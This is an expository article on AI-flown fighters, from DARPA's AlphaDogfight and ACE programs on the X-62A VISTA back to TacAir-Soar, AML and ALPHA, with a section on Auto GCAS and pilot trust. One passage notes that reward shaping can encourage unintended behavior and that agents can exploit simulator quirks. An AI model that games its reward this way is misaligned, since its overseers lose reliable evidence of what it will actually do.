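# Flight testing of AI pilots from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A VISTA

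## Background: dogfighting, the ACE program and the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified by the US Air Force so that experimental software can fly it while a pilot on board stays ready to take control. AI agents, programs that choose an aircraft's control commands from moment to moment, first flew it in December 2022. In 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program begun in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. ACE's agents had learned to fight by trial and error in simulation. The program tested them in a real jet partly to see how they would behave and partly to find out whether pilots could come to rely on them.

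### Dogfights

A dogfight is close-range combat between aircraft. A fighter's gun fires straight ahead, so the pilot aims it by pointing the whole aircraft. Each pilot maneuvers to point their aircraft at the opponent while staying out of the opponent's line of fire.

Pilots learn to dogfight through basic fighter maneuvers, the standard turns and climbs of one-against-one combat, which they practice from set starting positions. The pilot begins behind the opponent in an offensive start and in front of the opponent in a defensive one. In a neutral start neither has the advantage, and typically the two aircraft fly toward each other and pass at close range, which pilots call the merge. After the merge, both turn hard to get behind the other, and a pilot who loses too much speed in a tight turn may have little left for the next one. Each pilot is trying to reach the control zone, which *AlphaDogfight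 Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes as the area from which a pilot can counter any defensive maneuver and keep the controlling position.

Software needs a stricter definition of success than being behind the other aircraft. The organizers of the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulator competition that preceded ACE's main work, therefore defined a weapons engagement zone, the region in front of an aircraft within which its weapon counts as able to hit. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the zone was a cone with a 2-degree aperture, extending from the nose and covering distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. An opponent inside it took damage at a rate of (3000 − d)/2500 per second, where d was the distance in feet, so the rate rose from zero at the far edge to 1 at the near edge. At 3,000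 feet, the cone was only about 105 feet wide, roughly twice the length of an F-16.

In beyond-visual-range combat, pilots find each other with radar or other sensors and fire missiles, which can do much of the turning themselves. Success depends on detecting the opponent early, avoiding detection, and deciding when to shoot and when to leave. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) recommended that researchers put more emphasis on this kind of combat. DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but it still chose the dogfight, for reasons related to the kind of software it wanted pilots to trust.

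### Autopilots and learned agents

In 1912 the Sperry Corporation built the first autopilot, which used measurements of heading and attitude to control the elevator and rudder, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* by the Air Force test pilot Search (2025). A common modern method, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, compares the actual state with the state an engineer wants, such as a given altitude. It then adds together corrections for the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers set the weight of each term and can explain what each one is for.

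Programmers can build a crude dogfighter by writing rules on top of such a controller. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the AlphaDogfight simulations, wrote several as practice opponents. One of them, DeMay and colleagues explain, could slow sharply when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent overshot. If a rule causes a bad maneuver, an engineer can find it and change it, but somebody has to anticipate each situation in advance. Search mentions an automatic gun-aiming system for the F-16, nicknamed Death Claw, that had some success against ground targets but was not a workable weapon against other aircraft.

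Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with training. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Over many repetitions the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the description covered the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and the actions were aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. The agent could issue commands 50 times a second for up to 300 seconds, or up to 15,000 times in one fight. Developers wrote the reward, and the agents learned their maneuvers in training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Ryan Hefron, later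 ACE's program manager, told reporters the program's agents had taught themselves through "billions" of simulations.

Training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numerical weights in which, as Gorton and colleagues put it, the rationale for an action is implicit. Each policy in the Lockheed Martin agent that Pope and colleagues built had a hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. No single weight represents a rule such as "break left if he is behind you". To find out what the agent will do, an engineer has to run it, and a finite number of runs covers only some of the situations it could meet.

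Training can also produce flaws that don't show up in an agent's scores. DeMay and colleagues warn that the extra rewards developers add for "good" behavior, to speed up learning, are prone to encouraging unintended behavior. An agent may also come to depend on quirks of the simulator. Dan Javorsek, ACE's first program manager, said in 2021 that this dependence had made earlier efforts brittle when they moved to the real world, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*. The difference between an agent's behavior in simulation and on the real aircraft is called the simulation-to-flight gap.

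The Air Force often calls such agents "non-deterministic", but randomness is a lesser problem than the difficulty of interpreting their networks. Some training methods do produce policies that choose actions partly at random, though a network that always responded to the same situation in the same way would be just as hard to interpret.

All this makes it hard to certify a learned agent, or show the authorities that it is safe to fly. When Pope and colleagues wrote, autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service used only deterministic, rule-based methods, which they attributed to a general lack of trust in AI. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. Run-time assurance avoids part of the problem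 by having a separate, simpler system monitor the complex controller and override it when a limit is near. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that run-time assurance can supervise controllers whose safety is difficult to verify. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude even if nobody understands why the agent dived, but it can't make the agent fight better.

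### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

DARPA announced ACE on May 8, 2019. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), Javorsek described a future in which AI handles the split-second maneuvering while the pilot directs a large number of uncrewed aircraft. The agency's program page, DARPA's *ACE*, describes the division of labor more precisely. The human may set the overall strategy, select targets and choose weapons, while the software flies the aircraft and handles the tactics of each engagement. This arrangement won't free the pilot's attention if the pilot doesn't trust the software and keeps watching it.

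Dogfighting was a challenge problem, a hard test case that stands in for a wider class of tasks. It has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. New fighter pilots learn it soon after they can take off, navigate and land, and DARPA argued that this training serves more to refine performance and trust than to prepare them for dogfights. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, later told Kohler that anyone who sees only a dogfighting aircraft "misses the point", because the lessons apply to any task one could give an autonomous system. That is a broad claim to base on one kind of task, and critics of the dogfight as a test have disputed it.

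### What ACE planned and what it flew

The original solicitation, reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), laid out a plan to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to "operationally representative" ones. By November 2020 the plan had three phases, with full-scale flights due in 2023. DARPA (2020) hired five developers to extend one-on-one fights to two-on-one and two-on-two. It had already hired Calspan, a flight-research company in Buffalo, New York, to work on the full-scale aircraft. Calspan (2020) announced a four-year, $14.1 million contract to modify up to four L-39 jet trainers and fly them over Lake Ontario.

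In the simulation phase, the winning AlphaDogfight agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020, and in February 2021 the teams moved on to fights of two aircraft against one, with a simulated missile as well as a gun. Johns Hopkins APL expected dogfights between live subscale aircraft later that year, and The War Zone reported that both propeller and jet models would take part.

DARPA dropped the planned subscale phase. Hefron said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that using VISTA had let the program skip that phase and save a year or more. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists live subscale aircraft among the laboratory's contributions to ACE, but these aircraft served to reduce risk and did not become the intermediate test stage DARPA had planned.

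The full-scale plan changed more than once. In February 2022 DARPA sought new bids for this part of the program in *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), this time to convert existing F-16s into testbeds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*. Lockheed Martin won $11.7 million for the full-scale work, with completion due in December 2023, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Lockheed Martin for ACE programme*. But the dogfights took place on the X-62A, which neither contract had produced. DARPA's retrospective summary, also titled *ACE*, places all the demonstrations of autonomous combat maneuvers on that aircraft, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 2023 and 2024, and mentions neither the L-39s nor the converted F-16s. It describes an AI-flown F-16 against a human-flown one,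 but not the live fights between mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that DARPA had named as the goal in 2019.

### The X-62A

ACE's flight program moved to the X-62A, an aircraft that was already thirty years old. It began as an F-16D and first flew in 1992 as VISTA, the Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, which was used to imitate other aircraft. In any F-16, the pilot's stick movements go to a flight control computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces. VISTA has an additional system that can change the response so that the jet handles like a different design. According to *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (Casem, 2021), almost a thousand students and staff of the Test Pilot School had used it by 2021, some of them to practice testing aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities.

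VISTA was built to test unusual control laws, which made it suitable for testing an AI pilot. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A on June 14, 2021, during an upgrade that replaced its simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which supports tests of autonomy software. The upgrade was for Skyborg, a project to develop common autonomy software for low-cost uncrewed aircraft, rather than for ACE. The Air Force Research Laboratory had invested $15 million in it, as Scott reports in *X-62 set to fly in support of Skyborg autonomy development*. ACE could skip its small aircraft largely because Skyborg had paid to get a large one ready.

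Testing on the X-62A follows ordinary flight-test practice. Crews divide a flight into test points, each a planned maneuver or engagement with set starting conditions. They stay within an envelope, the permitted range of speeds, altitudes, loads and distances. They start with the least risky conditions and move to riskier ones only when the results match expectations, a practice testers call buildup. A safety pilot monitors the agent and can disengage it, and automatic safety trips disconnect the software when the aircraft nears a preset limit.

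The X-62A also has shortcomings as a stand-in for a combat aircraft. Only one exists, and during ACE the agent did not have to find its opponent with sensors, because the other aircraft transmitted its own data. According to *Search*, that information amounted to fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits per second. In December 2025 the Air Force announced an upgrade that will add a radar, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025).

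### The organizations

Many organizations worked on ACE or on the aircraft, and some changed roles along the way.

| Organization | What it did |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Funded and managed ACE |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Paid for the X-62A's autonomy upgrade; flew its own beyond-visual-range agents on it in December 2022 (The Aviationist) |
| Air Force Test Pilot School | Operates the X-62A at Edwards; helped measure pilots' trust |
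| Johns Hopkins APL | Built the simulators and the software framework that lets different teams' agents fly the X-62A; wrote agents of its own |
| EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI | Wrote agents that flew the X-62A in December 2022 |
| Boeing, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems | Won contracts in 2020, with EpiSci and PhysicsAI, to develop dogfighting agents |
| SoarTech | Developed methods for measuring trust, and new cockpit interfaces |
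| University of Iowa | Flew L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded pilots' physiological responses |
| Dynetics | Studied, with Lockheed Martin, how well the agents' methods scale to large air battles |
| Calspan | Supports the X-62A; held the L-39 contract |
| Lockheed Martin | Supports the X-62A; held the later contract for full-scale aircraft |

### Three questions about the tests

The safety of the tests depends on the safety pilot, the automatic limits and the gradual buildup to riskier flights as much as on the agent, so an agent that fights badly can still complete a test program without hurting anyone.

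Judging how well the AI pilot fought requires knowing how often each side brought its weapons to bear, from which starting positions and under which rules. A safe flight is little evidence that it fought well. Hefron declined to give the outcomes of the first dogfights because they were classified.

People can rely on a poor system or refuse a good one, so pilots' trust in the software does not show whether they had good reason to trust it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its dependability warrants. DARPA aimed both to calibrate pilots' trust and to increase it. These aims agree only if pilots start out trusting the agent too little. If they trust it too much, calibrating their trust means reducing it.

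## Simulated air combat opponents before 2019

Research on algorithms for autonomous air combat goes back to the 1950s, according to Pope and colleagues. Much of the resulting software flew in simulators, where pilots trained against it or engineers used it to compare aircraft designs. Its developers could mostly ignore safety because a simulated opponent can't hurt anyone. Some wanted an opponent that behaved like a human pilot, and others wanted one that won. These goals can conflict, because an opponent that never makes human mistakes may be a poor substitute for a human enemy.

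### TacAir-Soar

Developers usually built simulated opponents by asking pilots what they do and turning their answers into rules. According to Gorton and colleagues, developers interview experts, draw up a conceptual model of what they learn and then write the program. This takes a lot of work, and knowledge can get lost at each step.

TacAir-Soar took this approach further than most. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) described it as a rule-based system that could fly most of the missions the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. They considered it novel mainly for its scale and its combination of many abilities. A TacAir-Soar pilot could track the situation around it, coordinate with people and other simulated aircraft, and accept new orders in flight.

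The program ran on Soar, a general framework for building agents out of if-then rules. Soar stores the agent's current information in a working memory, and a rule takes effect whenever its conditions match that memory. Some rules propose actions, called operators, and others assign preferences to them. Soar then selects one operator, and other rules apply it by changing the memory or sending commands to the aircraft.

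Suppose a simulated pilot is on patrol when a radar contact appears. One rule proposes continuing the patrol and another proposes an intercept. If the contact is hostile and the pilot's orders allow an attack, a third rule gives preference to the intercept, and Soar selects it. An intercept takes more than one stick movement, so Soar sets up a subgoal where other rules propose smaller steps, such as turning to a heading or closing to missile range. If new orders arrive halfway through, different rules match and the pilot can drop the intercept without finishing a script.

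As with any rule-based pilot, people had to write all this in advance, and TacAir-Soar needed rules for every kind of mission it flew.

TacAir-Soar's largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise in 1997, in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. By 1999 the Navy had it at a simulation laboratory at Oceana Naval Air Station in Virginia, and the Air Force Research Laboratory was using it in Mesa, Arizona. The 1997 exercise is good evidence that a rule-based pilot could handle a wide range of missions reliably enough for an operational training exercise, but weak evidence about dogfighting, because TacAir-Soar's job was to supply believable aircraft. TacAir-Soar pilots had also fought expert human pilots in simulation, but under constrained conditions.

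### NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

NASA had tried a different method almost thirty years earlier. Its Langley Research Center was building a simulator in which two pilots sat in separate 40-foot spheres and each saw a projected image of the other's aircraft. Langley wanted a computer opponent that would fly consistently, so that differences between pilots would not distort its comparisons of aircraft. In 1968 it hired Decision Science, a San Diego company, to write the program for this opponent.

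Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, explain why they gave up on programming the textbook maneuvers. One training text prescribed a particular maneuver for when it "becomes apparent" that the pilot can't stay inside the opponent's turn, and they saw no practical way to program such an instruction. Fighter pilots also reported rarely finishing a textbook maneuver, because the opponent keeps changing the situation.

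Their program, Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), searched for a good move instead. At each decision point it fitted a curve to the opponent's recent path and extended it to predict where the opponent would be. It then predicted its own position for several trial maneuvers, each a combination of bank angle, lift and thrust. It scored every predicted outcome with 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent would be in front and whether the opponent would be able to see it. The score was

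V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₁₅q₁₅,

where each q was 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w was a weight that the user could change. AML flew the trial maneuver with the highest score and then started again. In close combat the interval between decisions was typically between half a second and a second and a half. The weights were usually all 1, so a maneuver with eleven favorable answers beat one with nine.

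Burgin and colleagues reported that, even with this crude scoring, AML "wins" (their quotation marks) most of its engagements against experienced fighter pilots. It sometimes reversed a maneuver shortly after choosing it, which often helped by confusing the human opponent.

*Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) reports that pilots who lost to AML tended to complain that its aircraft did things a real one couldn't. The complaint was reasonable, since the original program used a simplified model of its aircraft. The developers responded with a version that moved simulated control surfaces and obeyed the same equations of motion as the pilot's aircraft. *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* (Hankins, 1979) evaluated a version with a very complete aerodynamic model alongside a much simpler one, and found that both "competed extremely well"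 against highly trained US fighter pilots. AML's success therefore probably didn't depend on an unrealistic aircraft.

Winning also depended on the definition of a shot. In AML, a gun-firing position required the opponent to be within 3,000 feet and within 10 degrees of the attacker's nose, with the attacker no more than 60 degrees off the opponent's tail. The AlphaDogfight Trials used a cone about a tenth as wide at maximum range but did not restrict the angle from the tail, so wins in the two simulators are hard to compare.

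AML had a more worrying flaw in near-vertical flight. The aircraft's nose could pass the vertical before its direction of travel did, and the program could then wrongly reverse its commands over several decisions until the aircraft stalled. Burgin and Sidor wrote that it looked as if AML didn't know what to do. Although AML could beat experienced pilots, it could lose control of its aircraft in a situation that might arise in any dogfight. In a simulator, the only consequence was a lost fight.

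Later versions of AML moved closer to TacAir-Soar's approach. Northrop wanted to run AML on a minicomputer that was too slow to search through trial maneuvers, so the developers replaced the search with if-then rules. To make the rule-based version less predictable, they added some basic fighter maneuvers that it chose partly using pseudo-random numbers. A version for General Electric's simulator had three skill levels, named "ace", "average" and "grape". The goal of the 1988 work for NASA's Dryden flight research center was that the logic "should eventually drive an actual aircraft in real flight".

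### Dynamic programming

AML judged a maneuver by the position it would lead to a short time later. A good position now may still lead to a bad one ten seconds from now, for instance if the aircraft has used up its speed to get there. Dynamic programming, a method that Richard Bellman created in the 1950s, deals with this by giving each situation a value that already takes the best later choices into account. Gorton and colleagues write the rule as

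V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next situations s′. T is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. Once the values are known, the agent simply picks the action with the highest expected total.

The classical method is difficult to apply to a dogfight because there are so many situations to evaluate. Ten variables, each divided into 20 steps, produce about ten trillion combinations. The method also assumes perfect knowledge of T, which in a fight depends partly on what the opponent will do.

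Approximate dynamic programming estimates the values of states statistically instead of computing them exactly. McGrew, How and colleagues applied it to air combat around 2010. Pope and colleagues note that many researchers using such methods had to simplify the algorithm or the simulated world to get a nearly optimal answer in reasonable time. An agent that plays a simplified dogfight almost perfectly may not play a realistic one well. Still, the approach removed the need to write tactics by hand, and the deep reinforcement learning agents of the AlphaDogfight Trials built on the same Bellman equation.

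### ALPHA and genetic fuzzy trees

ALPHA, the best-publicized of these systems, combined readable rules with automatic tuning. Psibernetix, a company founded by Nick Ernest, began developing it with the Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. Ernest and Cohen (2016) wrote in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* that its main purpose was to serve as an intelligent enemy for pilots to train against in AFSIM, an Air Force combat simulator. They also hoped it would lead to uncrewed aircraft that could fight alongside crewed ones.

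ALPHA's rules used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An ordinary rule might treat an opponent as "close" at 2,999 feet but not at 3,001, whereas a fuzzy system gives "close" a membership value between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with distance.

Gorton and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes the aircraft jink, or turn suddenly to spoil the enemy's aim, if the enemy is in pursuit and close. Suppose that "close" has the value 1 at 1,000 feet or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at 5,000 feet. An enemy at 2,000 feet is then close to degree 0.75. Suppose also that the enemy's heading makes it "in pursuit" to degree 0.6. Fuzzy logic commonly takes the smaller value for "and", so the rule holds to degree 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the aircraft jinks. If the enemy drops back to 3,400 feet on the same heading, "close" falls to 0.4 and so does the value of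 the rule, so the aircraft does not jink.

Such rules are easy to read, but a single system needs one for every combination of its inputs. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs, so with three labels for each, such as "near", "medium" and "far", a single system would need more than 10⁷¹ rules. A fuzzy tree avoids this by splitting the decision among small systems that pass their results to one another. If each system combined two inputs with three labels each, 149 systems with a total of 1,341 rules could handle 150 inputs. However, the tree may miss interactions between inputs on different branches.

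One of ALPHA's branches measured how threatened each aircraft was. Its first system calculated an effective range from the distance between the two aircraft and their altitudes. A second system combined that range with the enemy's direction and turn rate to give a "defensiveness" score between 0 and 100 percent. ALPHA used the score to plan evasive maneuvers and to decide when to fire a missile defensively. Other branches handled firing, evasion, situational awareness and overall tactics.

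The developers wrote some of the tactics by hand, drawing on expert pilots, and used a genetic algorithm for the tuning. Such an algorithm tests a population of candidate controllers and builds the next population from the more successful ones, with some variation. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014) describes an earlier system, LETHA, in which a genetic algorithm created the rules and adjusted the membership functions. For ALPHA, Psibernetix used a training program called EVE, itself a genetic fuzzy tree. Each candidate fought in its own copy of AFSIM, first against the laboratory's older controller and later against fixed versions of ALPHA.

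The score guiding this process rewarded kills and penalized misses and losses. It also subtracted each aircraft's defensiveness throughout the mission, so a version of ALPHA that won without coming near the enemy's missile range scored higher than one that barely escaped. As in reinforcement learning, the developers wrote the score and the software found behavior that raised it, but the result was still a set of rules with names people could understand. Ernest and Cohen said they could translate the rules into formal logic, so that a program could check a safety property for all possible starting conditions at once. Such a check gives a much stronger guarantee than a finite number of test flights, but only for the properties engineers think to specify.

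### ALPHA's matches against Gene Lee

The mission that Ernest and Cohen analyzed took place entirely beyond visual range, so nobody had to turn inside an opponent or aim a gun, although Route Fifty's *When AI goes Top Gun* (2016) called the matches a "dogfight". ALPHA flew four red fighters against two blue ones that began 54 nautical miles away. All the aircraft had the same flight performance. Each blue fighter carried four long-range and four short-range missiles and had the support of a radar aircraft, while each red one carried four medium-range missiles and relied on its own sensors. Both sides had the same total number of missiles, but the blue side could see farther and shoot first.

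It made good use of the extra aircraft. In one tactic, two red fighters approached from opposite sides, and one fired a missile that was unlikely to hit but forced a blue fighter to turn away. The second red fighter then fired at the blue fighter, which had lost its best escape route.

Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, took manual control of the blue side. Route Fifty described him as an expert fighter pilot, but Ernest and Cohen describe him as a former air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft. They say he had also flown in several types of fighter and taught adversary tactics. Lee easily beat the laboratory's older controller. In repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA, he scored no kills, and it shot him down every time after long engagements.

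The most useful evidence here is that the same expert, Lee, found ALPHA's predecessor easy and ALPHA unbeatable. This shows that ALPHA was a much better training opponent, but it doesn't give a win rate against fighter pilots. Ernest and Cohen did not report how many times Lee flew, and they left formal results to later papers. Design Engineering reported that ALPHA had also beaten other experts, but gave no names or scores.

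Lee also co-wrote the paper and had helped develop ALPHA's tactics. Knowing those tactics should have made it easier for him to win, but he was not an independent judge. The in-house interface gave human opponents what Ernest and Cohen called a "modest, but reasonable" amount of control over two aircraft, far less than two pilots in two cockpits would have. ALPHA could reassess the situation and issue orders to four aircraft about every 6.5 milliseconds. Some of its advantage may have come from coordinating several aircraft faster than one person could, which would matter in a real battle but is weak evidence of who would win one-on-one.

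### From simulators to real fighters

None of these systems had controlled a full-size fighter in a fight. AML came closest to a dogfighting pilot. Its developers had wanted to put it in a real aircraft, but its wins over people came in Langley's simulator. TacAir-Soar's main achievement was flying many kinds of mission, and ALPHA's published matches involved missiles at long range. There were few comparisons with human pilots, and the rules varied too much between them to show whether the software improved from one decade to the next.

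The simulators also left out much of the work of flying. AML's original version sent rotation rates to the display program and omitted the aircraft's handling qualities. Even most of the deep reinforcement learning systems that Pope and colleagues surveyed either chose from high-level maneuvers or flew in low-fidelity simulators. An agent flying a real F-16 would have to turn its tactics into continuous control commands, and the aircraft might not respond quite as the simulator had.

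## The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System and pilot trust

The Air Force developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to take control from a fighter pilot and pull the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It uses no machine learning and plays no part in tactics, but it matters to the history of AI pilots because fighter pilots disliked it at first and trusted it a few years later, and researchers interviewed and surveyed them while their opinions were changing.

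The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

### How the system works

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a cycle of five steps. The system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain and projects its path over the map. It then builds a profile of the nearby ground and compares the path with the profile, using a model of how the F-16 would fly a recovery. If a recovery is about to become impossible, the system starts one and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has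 passed.

The system recovers the aircraft by rolling it to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, which presses pilots into their seats with five times their normal weight. The roll comes first because a wing lifts toward the top of the aircraft, so pulling hard while upside down would steepen the dive. On the head-up display, two chevrons move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act. The pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

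The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out in order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system puts not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits to pull up until a competent pilot would already have done so. Pulling up early whenever the terrain or the aircraft's position was in doubt would prevent more collisions, but fighter pilots dive toward the ground on purpose, and an early pull-up would spoil an attack. This order of priorities also made sense for safety. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots turned off older, warning-only systems because of nuisance warnings,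 which left them with no protection. The designers accepted that their system would miss a few crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds that had happened before.

In 1997, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit to establish how late an automatic recovery had to begin to avoid being a nuisance. They rated their anxiety after each run, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these flights showed that time was a better measure and that one figure fitted many conditions. Pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would still clear the ground. Engineers had to allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the aircraft model within those 1.5 seconds.

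### How much height a recovery needs

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots, or 844 feet per second, with its wings already level. If its speed stays constant and the full pull begins at once, the height it loses before reaching level flight is

h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the load in g and γ is the dive angle. For a 5 g pull this gives about 1,560 feet.

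The aircraft is also descending at almost 600 feet per second, so one second spent rolling upright and building up the pull raises the total to about 2,160 feet, the lowest height from which the aircraft could recover over flat ground. Adding the 1.5 seconds gives about 3,060 feet, and any activation above that would count as a nuisance.

A gentler recovery would have to start much sooner, though pilots might find it more acceptable. At 3 g, the pull alone takes about 3,030 feet, so the system would have to act about 2.4 seconds before a 5 g pull had to begin, which is well over the 1.5-second limit.

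### Three decades of testing

Engineers began work on the system in 1984, on an experimental F-16. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter and worked only in part of the aircraft's flight envelope. Versions with a digital terrain map followed between 1990 and 1992. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the project. Sweden joined and helped pay for the nuisance flights and for a 1998 version that covered the full envelope.

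The system took another sixteen years to reach ordinary squadrons, and the obstacles were only partly technical. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), it "met fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed ground collisions weeded out weak pilots. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment, so backers presented the system as both.

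The case for automatic ground collision avoidance became much stronger after 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accident rates. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data and found that an earlier study had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate rates from it. With the hours added, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. A Defense Department safety council then found that ground warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes.

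Shapiro reports that in the final research program, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 550. However, they were planned tests, and an unconscious pilot may leave the aircraft in a position the testers didn't think to try.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

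The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack.

The best-known save came in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the software rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it up. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had recovered the jet until they watched the head-up display recording.

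The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli division gave these higher figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s.

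The company's figures may be several years old, because they also appear on a web page that describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a future event. Even so, the system has already saved more than the ten people the Air Force expected it to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any pull-ups pilots did not need. The US Navy is also adopting the system for its F/A-18E/F and EA-18G jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

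### What pilots thought of it

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and several colleagues studied the test pilots first. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 15 of them, all of whom had flown with the system. These pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and its use of a recovery they had learned to fly themselves. Koltai and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found that pilots who respected the people who had built the system trusted it more before flying it.

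These pilots were unusual because they knew the engineers and had watched the system work many times. Squadron pilots had seen much less of it. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarizes a study that followed squadron pilots from 2015 to 2018 and included about 500 F-16 pilots.

| | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Varied widely, "moderate at best" |
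| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high among all groups |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. An early save and technical explanations of the errors raised trust. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots often blamed faults on hardware, which let them keep trusting the system as a whole.

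Lyons called the student's rescue the tipping point, because pilots could watch the video. By the third year it had become "kind of legendary". Pilots had also practiced the recovery by triggering it themselves with a related function called PARS. A new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern in the second year but did little lasting damage to trust. By the third year pilots understood the problem, could predict it and knew that a fix was coming.

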